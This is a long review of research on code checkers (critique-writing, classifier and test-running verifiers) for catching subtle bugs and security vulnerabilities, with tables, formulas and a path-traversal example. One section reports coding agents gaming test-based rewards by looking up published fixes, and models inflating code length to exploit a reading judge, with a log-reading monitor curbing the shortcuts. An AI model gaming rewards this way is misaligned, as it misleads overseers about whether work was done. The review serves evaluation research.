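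SWE-RM and GenRM do not settle the comparison either. SWE-RM, a checker for software repair, reported a gain over rewards from running the code, and GenRM's matched experiment was in mathematics. A team could test the question directly by training two checkers from the same model on Aletheia's 50,000 training lists, one with the pairwise loss above and one with reinforcement learning on its written reasoning. Both would then choose programs from the hard lists. A third checker that names a program without any reasoning would show whether a gain came from the critique or from answering in words. Until someone runs an experiment like this, the claim that critiques catch subtle flaws in code that classifiers miss rests on analogy with mathematics.

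### Two programs are easier to judge than one

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested many more models in *CodeJudgeBench* but did not train any. Their benchmark has 5,352 pairs of responses, mostly complete programs or repairs to faulty ones. In each pair, one response passed every test and the other failed at least one. The code came from models that were strong at the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its errors resemble those a reviewer might meet more closely than the errors in most older benchmarks do.

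Of the 26 models tested, those with long-form reasoning consistently did best. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, outperformed specially trained judges of up to 70 billion parameters. AceCodeRM, a one-pass classifier for code, was among the models that did worse. This is the closest there is to evidence that reasoning beats classification on code, but AceCodeRM is a weak example of a classifier. It was trained on pairs written by the older GPT-4o, and on the Themis benchmark its 32-billion-parameter version scored only 73.7% on correctness, below its 7-billion-parameter version and well below Themis-RM-8B.

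Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to write their own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it, much as GenRM's checker did. This is sensible for a competition problem, because the problem statement describes exactly what the program should do. But a checker reviewing a change to a large codebase may not know enough to write its own version.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models judged code more accurately when they compared two responses than when they scored each one alone. This makes sense because putting the flawed path check beside a version that compares the path with `BASE + os.sep` prompts the question of what the separator is for. A checker that sees only the flawed version has to raise that question without the prompt. In mathematics, Toshniwal and colleagues similarly got better results by showing a model many solutions at once.

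Comparing pairs is practical for best-of-N, but it takes many more checker runs than scoring candidates separately. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the checker reads each pair in both orders, compared with 16 separate scores. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the two responses could change a model's accuracy substantially, so they ran every pair both ways and averaged the results. If swapping the order changes the verdict, the critique, however convincing, did not decide it.

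Aletheia's checkers also chose from lists, so most of the good results for reasoning on code come from a setting in which the checker can assume that one program is right and look for differences between the programs. A reviewer of a pull request usually has only one version of the new code, so those results probably overstate how often the same checker would detect a subtle flaw in a single program.

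### Whether critiques condemn sound code

A checker asked to critique code might report faults that aren't there. CriticGPT invented more bugs than human reviewers did. If critiques also made checkers return "incorrect" for correct programs more often, some of their advantage in catching flaws would be worthless, because a classifier could also catch more flaws if its users accepted more false alarms.

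None of the three benchmarks can show whether this happens, because each tests only whether the checker prefers the better program. A checker could find fault with every program and still get a perfect score. There appears to be no direct evidence on whether writing a critique raises the false alarm rate on code.

Aletheia shows that a misleading comment can turn a checker against correct code. Venkatkrishna and colleagues added misleading text to programs and recorded how often untrained reasoning models changed their answers. One addition was a comment on the correct program stating that it was incorrect. When the 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer in response, it switched to the wrong program 86% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did so 60% of the time, where random switching would give 50%. The larger model's changes therefore followed the comment more often, but these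 figures don't show how many answers changed in total.

Training with a long reasoning budget gave checkers considerable protection against misleading text. When the test set included six kinds of misleading text, the accuracy of the best 14-billion-parameter checker fell from 88.0% to 83.7%, while accuracy with short reasoning at the same size fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. The benefit was less consistent at 7 billion parameters. When both checkers had the smaller budget, the long-reasoning one scored 44.0% on misleading text and the short-reasoning one scored 52.2%. The long-reasoning checker needed four times that budget to do clearly better.

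The same kind of text can also help. Jiang and colleagues found that models judged responses better when they saw the author's comments and reasoning with the code. This makes it hard to give simple advice about whether a checker should read comments. An AI-written comment above the path check saying it blocks all traversal would be an honest mistake, and a checker would have to test the claim instead of relying on it.

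### An alarm that comes before its explanation

Long reasoning is slow, so it would be convenient if a checker could flag a problem before it finished writing. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, achieved this with a 2-billion-parameter checker on a related task. Their checker compares a coding assistant's report with the logs and documents the assistant had, and lists any claims these sources don't support, such as a claim that all tests passed when the log records two failures. The checker does not look for bugs in the code.

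The checker outputs a list of errors in a fixed format. The first seven tokens are always the same, and the eighth either closes the list, which means there are no errors, or begins the first error. The eighth token is therefore the verdict, and it comes before any quotation or description of the errors. Gong and Chen supplied the seven fixed tokens themselves and had the model generate only the eighth.

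On 2,015 reports, about half of them containing an unsupported claim, stopping early and supplying the fixed tokens cut processing time by 85%, from 446 seconds to 68. F1 was 83.43 with early stopping and 83.41 with the full list. Stopping early accounted for most of the saving. Supplying the fixed tokens saved less, and less still on better-optimised software. With early stopping, the developer learns that a report contains an unsupported claim but not where it is. Continuing until the checker had quoted the first unsupported passage still saved 52% of the time, though it missed a few of the locations that the full list would have given.

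This checker stays accurate when fixed text replaces its explanation because it decides before it explains. The same replacement would not work on a critique-first checker, whose verdict depends on a critique that differs for every program. In explaining how to adapt the method, Gong and Chen also say that a rationale before the decision cannot be replaced with fixed text. The result is therefore not evidence against critiques, and it does not offer a way to run them with less compute.

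A code checker that returns a list of well-explained problems looks like a critique-first checker, but it may have reached its verdict before writing any explanation. In that case, its explanations might help a developer find the flaw, but they did not help the checker detect it. People choosing a checker may not be able to tell from its interface which came first.

Gong and Chen's data also allow a rough comparison with a classifier, a one-pass model with 307 million parameters that the same research group had trained on the same material. The generative checker reached 77.7% recall with a false alarm rate of about 9%. The classifier's recall was higher (84.1%), but its F1 was only 77.3, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the sound reports. A developer would probably prefer the generative checker. But it was more than six times larger, and its advantage cannot have come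 from a critique, because it gave its verdict before explaining anything.

The way the question was asked also affected the balance between recall and precision. When Gong and Chen had the same generative checker answer true or false instead of opening a list, on a separate set of development data, its recall fell from 94.7% to 88.1% and its precision rose from 94.0% to 96.3%. Comparisons between checkers that report only one of these figures can therefore mislead, and a fair test would compare recall at the same false alarm rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2026), a study by Chegini and colleagues that Gong and Chen cite, found that reasoning improved overall accuracy in detecting unsafe and invented text but hurt recall at critical cut-offs. If that held for code, a team that could tolerate very few false alarms might catch more flaws with a classifier, even if the critique-first checker were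 better on average.

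## Checkers that run the code compared with checkers that read it

The checkers covered so far judge a program by reading it. The main alternative is to write tests, run the program on them and judge it by the results. A checker that does this doesn't have to predict what a line of code will do, because it can run the code, but it still has to choose the inputs.

For the path check, one test is enough:

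```python
import pytest
import files   # the module that contains open_user_file

def test_neighbouring_folder(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
    base = tmp_path / "data"
    neighbour = tmp_path / "data-private"
    base.mkdir()
    neighbour.mkdir()
    (neighbour / "keys.txt").write_text("secret")
    monkeypatch.setattr(files, "BASE", str(base))
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        files.open_user_file("../data-private/keys.txt")
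```

The test creates two folders and checks that the function refuses to open a file in the second. The flawed function opens the file, so the test fails, and any developer can rerun the test to confirm the problem. A critique that reports the same problem could be wrong, so someone would have to check it.

But the test exists only if somebody thinks of a neighbouring folder. Reading the code helps, because comparing prefixes without a separator is a known mistake, and a checker that writes tests from the task description alone can't see that comparison. The two methods therefore work well together, since a checker can use the critique to choose an input and then run the test to find out whether the complaint is right. OpenAI's deployed reviewer, for example, can run code as well as read it.

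### Generated tests against classifiers

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that return only a score with models that write tests, though not critiques. GPT-4o wrote good and deliberately faulty solutions to short Python problems, and the researchers kept five per problem, ranging from fully correct to almost entirely wrong. Each test-writing model wrote ten tests per problem and ranked the solutions by how many they passed. The table shows how often each checker ranked the correct solution first. Guessing would do so 20% of the time.

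| Checker | Method | HumanEval+ problems | MBPP+ problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Writes tests | 88.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Writes tests | 79.1 | 68.5 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Returns a score | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | Returns a score | 76.2 | 75.1 |

o3-mini's tests beat every classifier, but the two 32-billion-parameter models split the results. Much of o3-mini's lead probably came from its being a better model. Tests had a clearer advantage at identifying the worst solution, which Qwen's tests did for 80.7% and 73.9% of problems, compared with 53.5% and 39.2% for AceCodeRM. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are best treated as a baseline. The flaws were also mostly not subtle, since neighbouring solutions in the ranking typically differed on about a quarter of the tests.

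More tests helped the stronger models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the HumanEval+ problems rose from 78.4% with five tests to 91.6% with 25, though on the MBPP+ problems it levelled off at around 80%.

Every model that Ficek and colleagues tried wrote worse tests when it could see the solution being tested, even when the prompt warned that the solution might be wrong. The tests tended to match whatever the code did. This is a problem for the path check, because the code contains the best clue to the flaw. One possible compromise is for one model to read the code and propose inputs, and for a second model to decide what should happen on each input from the task description alone.

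### Giving each assertion its share of the credit

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair real software issues and to write tests of its repairs. Each test contains several assertions, or statements of what should be true. To measure what a test could catch, they made faulty versions of each repair using fixed rules and a separate model, and added incorrect repairs from Qwen's other attempts at the same issue. They rewarded each test for the share of these programs it detected, with a bonus for detecting all of them.

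A single reward for the whole test doesn't show which assertions did the work. Mohsin and colleagues therefore divided the credit for each faulty version equally among the assertions that detected it:

credit of an assertion = sum, over the faulty versions it detects, of (weight of that type of fault ÷ number of assertions that detect the version)

They then divided each assertion's credit by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a corrected path check, with three invented faulty versions and equal weights:

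| Assertion | Check removed | Path not resolved first | Separator missing | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses `../../etc/passwd` | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 28% |
| Refuses `/etc/passwd` | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Refuses `../data-private/keys.txt` | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 61% |

The third assertion gets the most credit because only it detects the missing separator. Training then reinforces the words of that assertion more strongly than those of the other assertions. It does so only when the attempt scored above average for its issue and either the repair was correct or the test caught every faulty version.

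To compare checkers fairly, Mohsin and colleagues gave versions of the model with different training the same fixed set of repairs.

| Training | Incorrect repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Imitating recorded repair attempts | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Also rewarded for correct repairs | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Also rewarded for detecting faults | 87.4% | 80.0% |

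Compared with imitation alone, the full training raised recall from 73.0% to 87.4% and lowered the false alarm rate from 28% to 20%. This is good evidence that the tests improved, because a checker that had only become stricter would have raised more false alarms. The median test had no assertions before training, so it could not reject anything, and had 11 afterward.

The checker was still far from reliable, since only 41.7% of the repairs it accepted were correct, up from 26.8%. The share was probably low because incorrect repairs heavily outnumbered correct ones. Most of the improvement came from rewarding fault detection at all, and dividing the credit by assertion added 3.3 points. When the researchers shuffled the credit among the assertions, the share fell to 31.5%, so it mattered which assertions received it.

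The checker also did worse on unfamiliar faults. It rejected 91% of faulty versions made by the rules used in training, but only 74% of incorrect repairs that other models had produced naturally. A test that catches every example in a set can still miss others. If it catches all M faulty versions drawn at random from one source, then with 95% confidence the share of that source's faults it misses is at most:

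1 − 0.05^(1/M)

For 20 faulty versions this is about 14%. The formula gives no guarantee for faults from another source, such as a different model or an attacker.

Mohsin and colleagues counted a version as faulty only if the benchmark's own tests rejected it, so if none of those tests included a neighbouring folder, a checker that detected the missing separator would get no credit for it. The study also compared test-writing checkers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they catch more flaws than critique-first checkers.

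### When the tests are wrong

Test-writing checkers can reject good code for reasons unrelated to the task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write an executable checker for each of 222 tasks, 47 of which were software repairs. They ran these checkers on hidden solutions known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On the software repairs, they accepted an average of 40.2% of valid solutions, a false alarm rate close to 60%.

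The high recall is partly misleading, because a checker that rejects everything catches every flaw. In detailed records for nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of the false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the 19 models, but in separate runs about a third of its checkers rejected every solution.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements the models had invented. On a repair task for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, two checkers rejected all four correct repairs because they treated a folder of legitimate plotting code as off limits. The model had first tried its checkers on sample solutions, but those only changed files outside that folder. A checker judging fixes to the path check could fail the same way if it searched the source code for `commonpath`. It would reject the equally good fix of adding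 a separator, and testing it on a sample solution that used `commonpath` would not reveal the mistake.

A bad test can also make working code worse. In *EXECCRITIC*, by Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), one agent writes a test instead of a critique, and another repairs the code without being able to change that test. The repair agent, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without generated tests. It solved 57.3% with tests written by the same base model and 65.3% with tests written by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

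Training the test writer made its tests useful. Afterward, 62.2% of them failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution, up from 22.2%. With both agents trained, the repair agent solved 68.3% of the issues on its own and 72.6% with the generated tests. The tests added 4.3 points, and the rest of the improvement over 61.2% came from a better repair agent.

One of the examples is a subtle flaw in a repair to Django, a Python web framework. The repair was supposed to reject arguments of the wrong type, but it checked the type only if the argument was not empty, so an empty list got through. The generated test used an empty list, and the agent corrected the condition.

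Tao and colleagues require each test to fail on the original code, which helps filter out tests unrelated to the reported issue. But if a change introduces a new security flaw, a test aimed only at that flaw would pass on the original code, so the system would discard the test. The design is therefore good for confirming that a reported bug is gone, but poorly suited to finding bugs that the repair added.

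Using separate agents doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into programming problems without changing the correct answers. In one problem, the program must determine whether swapping numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. The false statement suggested that the lists were sorted. From 64 candidates, at least one of them correct, the checker selected a program that found the first even number in the second list and treated every number after it as even too. The generated tests used only lists for which this was true, so the program passed.

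With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, false statements lowered the share of HumanEval+ problems for which the checker picked a correct program from 85.8% to 72.0%. In 12.0% of cases, up from 4.7%, a correct program was available but the checker picked a wrong one. The model also wrote fewer tests that contradicted the false statement, and this drop was larger than for smaller models.

Adding tests from the same source barely helped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of correct selections from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate auditor that did not rely on the false premise raised it to 81.8%. He and colleagues planted the false statements themselves and used models that are now old and mostly small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, though the mechanism probably does. If a task description wrongly says that file names never contain `..`, the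 programmer and the test writer may both overlook paths that lead to neighbouring folders. A critique-first checker that trusts the same description could make the same mistake.

### Where reading fails and where running fails

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a checker that the Qwen team at Alibaba built for entire software projects. The checker often read the code without running it, then gave good marks to plausible projects that did not work. Telling it to write tests was not enough, because tests of individual functions could pass in a project that failed to start, so the team told it to run each project from end to end. Later instructions also stopped it from repairing projects before judging them and from excusing failed tests.

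The first version that ran tests picked the best of up to four projects 57.9% of the time, and the fourth did so 67.4% of the time. A fifth version with more detailed rules dropped to 59.6%. The fourth version's wrong choices were still serious, since the average gap in test score between its choice and the best project did not shrink. The team gave no score for the version that mostly read the code, so it is unknown how much running the code helped.

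Judges that read code were also easier to exploit in training. When a judge scored web pages from screenshots and source code, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this problem.

Coding agents trained on test results found ways to pass the tests without solving the task themselves, such as looking up the published fix. Across three benchmarks, an average of 28.6% of attempts passed the tests while using such a shortcut. Adding a monitor that read the agent's log of commands during training reduced this to 0.6%. The monitor also defined what counted as a shortcut, so the 0.6% figure may be too low. Still, reading the log revealed behaviour that test results could not, because tests check only the finished program.

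Running tests is also slow, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes it as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. Checkers that read code avoid this delay, though a long critique also takes time to generate.

### Flaws that leave the output unchanged

None of these studies counted security flaws, so any conclusion about them has to rest on how the two methods work.

| Type of flaw | Checker that runs tests | Critique-first checker that reads |
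|---|---|---|
| Wrong result on an input somebody has thought of | Catches it reliably if the expected result is right | Catches it if it follows the code correctly |
| Parts of a project that don't work together | Catches it in an end-to-end run | Often misses it |
| Wrong result on an input nobody has thought of | Misses it | Can notice the faulty line and work out the input |
| Misunderstood requirement | Misses it if the test writer shares the misunderstanding | Misses it if the checker shares the misunderstanding |
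| Insecure method that gives normal results | Usually passes it | Can recognise the method |

The last row shows the main reason to read code. Suppose a function creates password-reset codes with Python's ordinary random-number generator, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. The codes have the right length, differ from each other and work when users enter them, so every functional test passes, but somebody reading the function can see which generator it uses. Similarly, a login function that writes passwords to a log file passes its functional tests because the login still works. A test could check for either problem, but only if somebody had already identified it as a risk.

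Even the corrected path check has a flaw of this kind. It resolves the path, checks it and then opens the file. An attacker who can change files in `/srv/data` could replace the file with a link to another location after the check and before the file opens. An ordinary test would almost never hit that brief interval. A checker that reads the code could notice the problem, but might also report it in a program where no attacker can write to the folder. A test can't easily settle whether the complaint is valid, because that depends on who has access to the server.

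This makes critiques the more promising way to find security flaws that functional tests don't cover. Benchmarks with test-based labels, such as Aletheia's, can't confirm this, because a program with predictable reset codes would pass the tests and be labeled correct.

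## Tests on known security vulnerabilities and audits of the reasons given

Functional tests can miss security flaws, such as a login function that writes passwords to a log file, so studies of these flaws need another source of labels. When a project fixes a vulnerability that has a public record (a CVE), most studies label the pre-fix version of the function as vulnerable. Classifiers trained on such examples scored well for years, partly because of faults in the data.

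### Why classifiers looked better than they were

Ding, Fu and colleagues examined the datasets behind these scores in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Large datasets usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But a fix may also change functions that weren't vulnerable, for example by tidying their spacing or updating how they call the repaired code. When people checked samples of the functions labelled vulnerable, only 24% in CodeXGLUE and 25% in BigVul were actually vulnerable, compared with 60% in DiverseVul. A classifier that predicts such labels well has mostly learned which functions security fixes tend to change.

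Ignoring formatting, Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes and 12.7% of those in BigVul exactly matched a training function. A model could get these right from memory. Random splits between training and test data also let models train on newer code than the code they were tested on, which never happens in use.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. It labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right. PrimeVul's training and test sets share no exact copies, and the test code is newer. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The drop shows that the old scores were nearly worthless as a guide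 to real use, but not how much each fault contributed, because labels, copies and dates all changed at once.

They also proposed a stricter measure, which sets the classifier's cut-off so that at most 0.5% of sound functions raise an alarm, then reports the share of vulnerabilities missed. Even that limit would allow up to 1,144 false alarms on PrimeVul's 228,800 sound functions. The measure requires a score, so it can be applied to a critique-first checker only if the checker gives a probability with its verdict, as GenRM does.

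### Telling a vulnerable function from its patch

A classifier can rely on surface features even when the labels are correct. Functions that copy memory or parse files have more vulnerabilities than most, so a model can do fairly well by flagging them without finding any flaw. PrimeVul's paired test removes this clue by having the checker judge both a vulnerable function and its patched version, which often differ by only a line or two. For the path check, the pair would be the flawed function and the version that compares the path with `BASE + os.sep`.

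A checker can get both verdicts right, call both versions vulnerable, call both safe, or get them the wrong way round. *TREAT* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the test, reports the first three outcomes separately, which makes it easy to see whether a model simply flags everything. Suppose a checker flags vulnerable versions with probability r and patched versions with probability f, and judges each version independently. Then:

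share of pairs with both verdicts right = r × (1 − f)

If the checker can't tell the versions apart, r equals f and the share is at most 25%, reached when both are 0.5. A checker that calls everything vulnerable gets half of its verdicts right but never judges both versions in a pair correctly.

GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than guessing on these pairs. That result is dated because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but the test is still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares vulnerability detectors on PrimeVul's paired set, which it reports as 5,480 pairs covering 88 types of weakness.

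However, patched code is not always safe. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li et al., 2025) describes a PrimeVul pair from a graphics library. The original flaw was a loop that counts down while an unsigned number is at least zero, which is always true, so the loop continues past the start of the array. The version that PrimeVul treats as patched came from an intermediate commit that only partly fixed this and introduced another vulnerability. A checker that flagged the patched version would be right, but the test would count a false alarm.

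### VulnLLM-R with and without reasoning

Nie and colleagues ran one of the closest tests of whether critiques help a checker find flaws in code. They tested VulnLLM-R, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis before giving a verdict. When it judges code vulnerable, it also names the type of weakness, using a standard catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration.

Two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, served as teachers. Each analysed every training example eight times, and Nie and colleagues kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. For a vulnerable function, the answer had to include the type of weakness, which is harder to guess than yes or no. For a sound function, "no" was enough, so at least one of the 16 attempts was likely to be right by chance. Using both teachers worked better than using either alone, which Nie and colleagues attribute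 partly to the teachers differing in their tendency to raise false alarms or miss flaws.

When every attempt failed, the researchers tried again with written advice on how to analyse that type of weakness. They wrote 73 pieces of advice, which added about 30% to the usable training data. For path traversal, the advice was to confirm that the code resolves the path, looks for traversal sequences and keeps access inside the allowed folders. This might not correct the verdict on the path check, because a teacher that treated `startswith` as keeping access inside the folder would conclude that the code did all three. The student did not receive the advice, just as GenRM's checker did not receive the reference solution.

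In the last stage, DeepSeek-R1 summarised the analyses and the student model trained on the summaries. This improved the results and shortened the output to an average of 362 tokens, so the critiques take less compute to generate than the long ones in the mathematics experiments. Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on the answer, but dropped it because the model began to miss many more vulnerabilities. Calling code safe was easier than naming the right weakness.

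To test whether the reasoning mattered, Nie and colleagues tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give the correct answer directly. This no-reasoning version is a generative checker that writes no critique, rather than a classifier that returns a score. The two probably perform similarly, since GenRM's direct version was the same kind of checker and did about as well as a classifier. The paper doesn't specify whether the no-reasoning version trained on exactly the same examples.

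The table gives F1 as a percentage. "Unfamiliar types" are types of weakness absent from training. The last column gives results for a version trained on both teachers' analyses before any filtering, advice or summaries.

| Test set | VulnLLM-R | No reasoning | Unfiltered reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, all types | 72.3 | 79.7 | 67.5 |
| Python, unfamiliar types | 71.9 | 49.7 | 58.0 |
| C, all types | 73.7 | 78.4 | 57.0 |
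| C, unfamiliar types | 77.6 | 68.3 | 35.9 |
| Java, a language absent from training | 87.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 |

The version of VulnLLM-R without reasoning scored 7.4 points higher on the full Python set and 4.7 points higher on the full C set. Those sets include the unfamiliar types, on which it did worse, so its lead on familiar types alone was probably larger. VulnLLM-R led on unfamiliar types by 22.2 points in Python and 9.3 in C, and it led on Java by 14.3. According to the paper's main text, VulnLLM-R performs better than the version without reasoning, but this appendix table supports that only for unfamiliar material.

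That still supports using critiques, because subtle flaws in new code often won't resemble the training data. It is also consistent with how GenRM and *GRAM* performed on unfamiliar data.

In four of the five rows, training on unfiltered synthetic reasoning (last column) gave worse results than training on no reasoning. Nie and colleagues think that a small model has to learn facts about security from the explanations as well as a way of reasoning, so wrong explanations do more harm than they would in mathematics. On this evidence, a critique helps only when the explanations used in training are good enough.

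The whole Python test has only 142 functions, so the result on six unfamiliar types rests on a small sample. The Java test is much larger, with 5,809 programs, but all of them come from Juliet, a collection of artificial examples whose C and C++ programs were in the training data. The model had therefore seen examples in the same style, although Java was new to it. Another table in the same appendix lists VulnLLM-R's F1 on C and C++ as 60.1% instead of 73.7%. F1 also doesn't show whether the reasoning version caught more flaws or raised fewer false alarms.

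Nie and colleagues also used their data to train LLMxCPG, an existing classifier that outputs a single word. It did worse than VulnLLM-R, but it reads only the parts of the program that a separate analysis extracts, so missing context may explain the result.

VulnLLM-R also made the kind of mistake that the corrected path check can cause. One test function checks that a file exists and then opens it, and VulnLLM-R warned that an attacker could swap the file in between. The reasoning was sound in general, but the function probably writes to protected system settings, where an ordinary user can't create the link needed for the attack. The code given to VulnLLM-R didn't show this.

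False alarms were a bigger problem on whole projects. Nie and colleagues gave several models the same tools for looking up related functions and ran them on five modified open-source projects. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two target vulnerabilities, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false alarm rate of the models tested, and in a separate trial it found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects. The experiment did not include the no-reasoning version, so VulnLLM-R's advantage may come more from its specialised training than from its written analysis. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialised training. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained to score code for security, beat much larger prompted models at judging incomplete code.

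### Patched functions and harmless rewrites

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, compared training with and without reasoning on more models. They use the term "semantic trap" for a checker that recognises vulnerable-looking code without understanding the flaw. They merged PrimeVul, DiverseVul and the C and C++ parts of CVEfixes, then made two datasets from the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, adding 19,418 patched versions of these functions to one and 19,418 unrelated sound functions to the other.

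GPT-5.4 wrote the training explanations using the code, the true label, the type of weakness and the developer's message about the fix, which was even more help than Gemini had when it wrote GenRM's rationales. Huang and colleagues then tuned five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, once to write reasoning before the verdict and once to give the verdict alone. As in VulnLLM-R, the verdict-only version answered in words and was not strictly a classifier.

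The table shows the published results averaged over the five models. The last column is recall minus the false alarm rate, which is zero for a checker that can't tell vulnerable code from sound code.

| Sound code in training | Sound code in test | Reasoning | Recall | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 |
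| Unrelated | Patched | No | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| Unrelated | Patched | Yes | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 |
| Patched | Patched | No | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| Patched | Patched | Yes | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 |

Without reasoning, models trained on unrelated code flagged almost every patched function. Reasoning cut these false alarms by about 39 points, which Huang and colleagues count as a clear benefit, but it also cut recall by about 37 points. The models mostly became less likely to call code vulnerable, and only slightly better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. When the models were trained on patches, the difference between recall and false alarms was larger without reasoning. On unrelated code, reasoning lowered recall by about 25 points and didn't reduce false alarms.

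F1 is misleading here because about 57% of the functions in the patched test were vulnerable, so a checker that flagged every function would score about 73%. The models without reasoning scored between 72.4% and 72.9% after training on unrelated code. Since flagging everything would score about the same, these results are almost no evidence that the models can tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

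The 94.6% false alarm rate may also overstate how often models mistake patched functions for vulnerable ones. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but their test sets must contain different ones, because the models ran without randomness and recall without reasoning still rose from 83.4% to 97.3% when the test set changed. Some of the vulnerable functions in the patched test set had probably been training examples, and a model that had memorised one would be likely to flag its nearly identical patch as well. Training and testing on the same dataset avoids this problem, and reasoning did not help in that setting.

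Wrong labels probably hurt the reasoning models more than the models trained on verdicts alone. At most 28% of the vulnerable functions could have come from PrimeVul. The rest came from DiverseVul and CVEfixes, where manual checks found 40% to 48% of the "vulnerable" labels wrong. For each mislabelled function, GPT-5.4 had to explain a vulnerability that wasn't there, and the reasoning models learned that explanation as well as the wrong verdict. This seems a plausible reason why reasoning did so poorly, given the VulnLLM-R result on unfiltered explanations, though Huang and colleagues did not test it.

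Models with reasoning were less affected when the code was rewritten without changing its meaning. Huang and colleagues changed the test functions in seven ways, including renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs, and adding comments or blank lines. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models without reasoning and by no more than about 1.1 points for models with it. The models without reasoning had evidently relied partly on surface features. The difference may be partly due to the reasoning models' lower starting scores, which left less room for a drop.

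Huang and colleagues also checked whether models did better when a patch changed more of the code. Without reasoning, they did, but the correlations were tiny, between −0.03 and −0.07 on a scale where −1 is a perfect relationship. With reasoning, there was no detectable relationship. Huang and colleagues warn that the models' low scores could have hidden one, so they don't claim that reasoning models are unaffected by the size of the change.

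The written reasoning did make the mistakes easier to study. A separate model compared each faulty analysis with GPT-5.4's explanation and sorted the mistake into one of eight categories. Misread control flow and mistakes about what library functions do caused a larger share of false alarms than of misses. In one setting with Qwen2.5-Coder, they caused 32.0% and 17.7% of false alarms but only 6.1% and 5.2% of misses. Misses came more often from applying the wrong category of weakness or misjudging how concurrent operations interact. Approving the path check because `startswith` seems to compare folders would be a miss caused by a mistake about a library function.

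### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

None of these scores measures whether a correct verdict was based on the actual flaw. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Beyond True or False* for ten models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The test had 114 known vulnerabilities, each with vulnerable and patched versions of the code. The models also saw the functions that called the code and the data types it used, so a wrong answer was less likely to come from missing context.

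Each model gave a verdict and a root cause, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of weakness to look for, for a total of 4,560 answers. To establish the true causes, GPT-5 combined the public record, the fix and the developers' discussions into a diagnosis. For 100 of the vulnerabilities, two security experts worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's diagnosis, and their conclusions matched it every time. People settled the causes of the other 14, where the evidence had conflicted.

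GPT-5 then judged whether each stated cause matched the true one, allowing different wording but not the wrong variable or function. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong cause. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements against those of human annotators and found that 9% of its mismatch judgements and 1.5% of its match judgements were wrong. If those rates hold for correct verdicts, the true share is about 29%, so GPT-5's errors don't explain the result.

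The 2,394 correct verdicts behind the 30.3% figure must include some on patched code, because the models gave only 2,280 verdicts on vulnerable functions. The share of correctly reported vulnerabilities with a wrong explanation could therefore be higher or lower than 30.3%. It was very high for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which, with the basic prompt, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%.

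The verdicts were also poor. Half the functions were vulnerable and half were patched, and only 52.5% of the verdicts were correct, barely better than guessing. Many of the wrong reasons probably came with verdicts that were right by luck. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. The finding that a good detection score can hide bad explanations should last longer. For the strongest models, F1 was around 60% to 65% when only the verdict counted and between 29% and 50% when the cause had to be right too.

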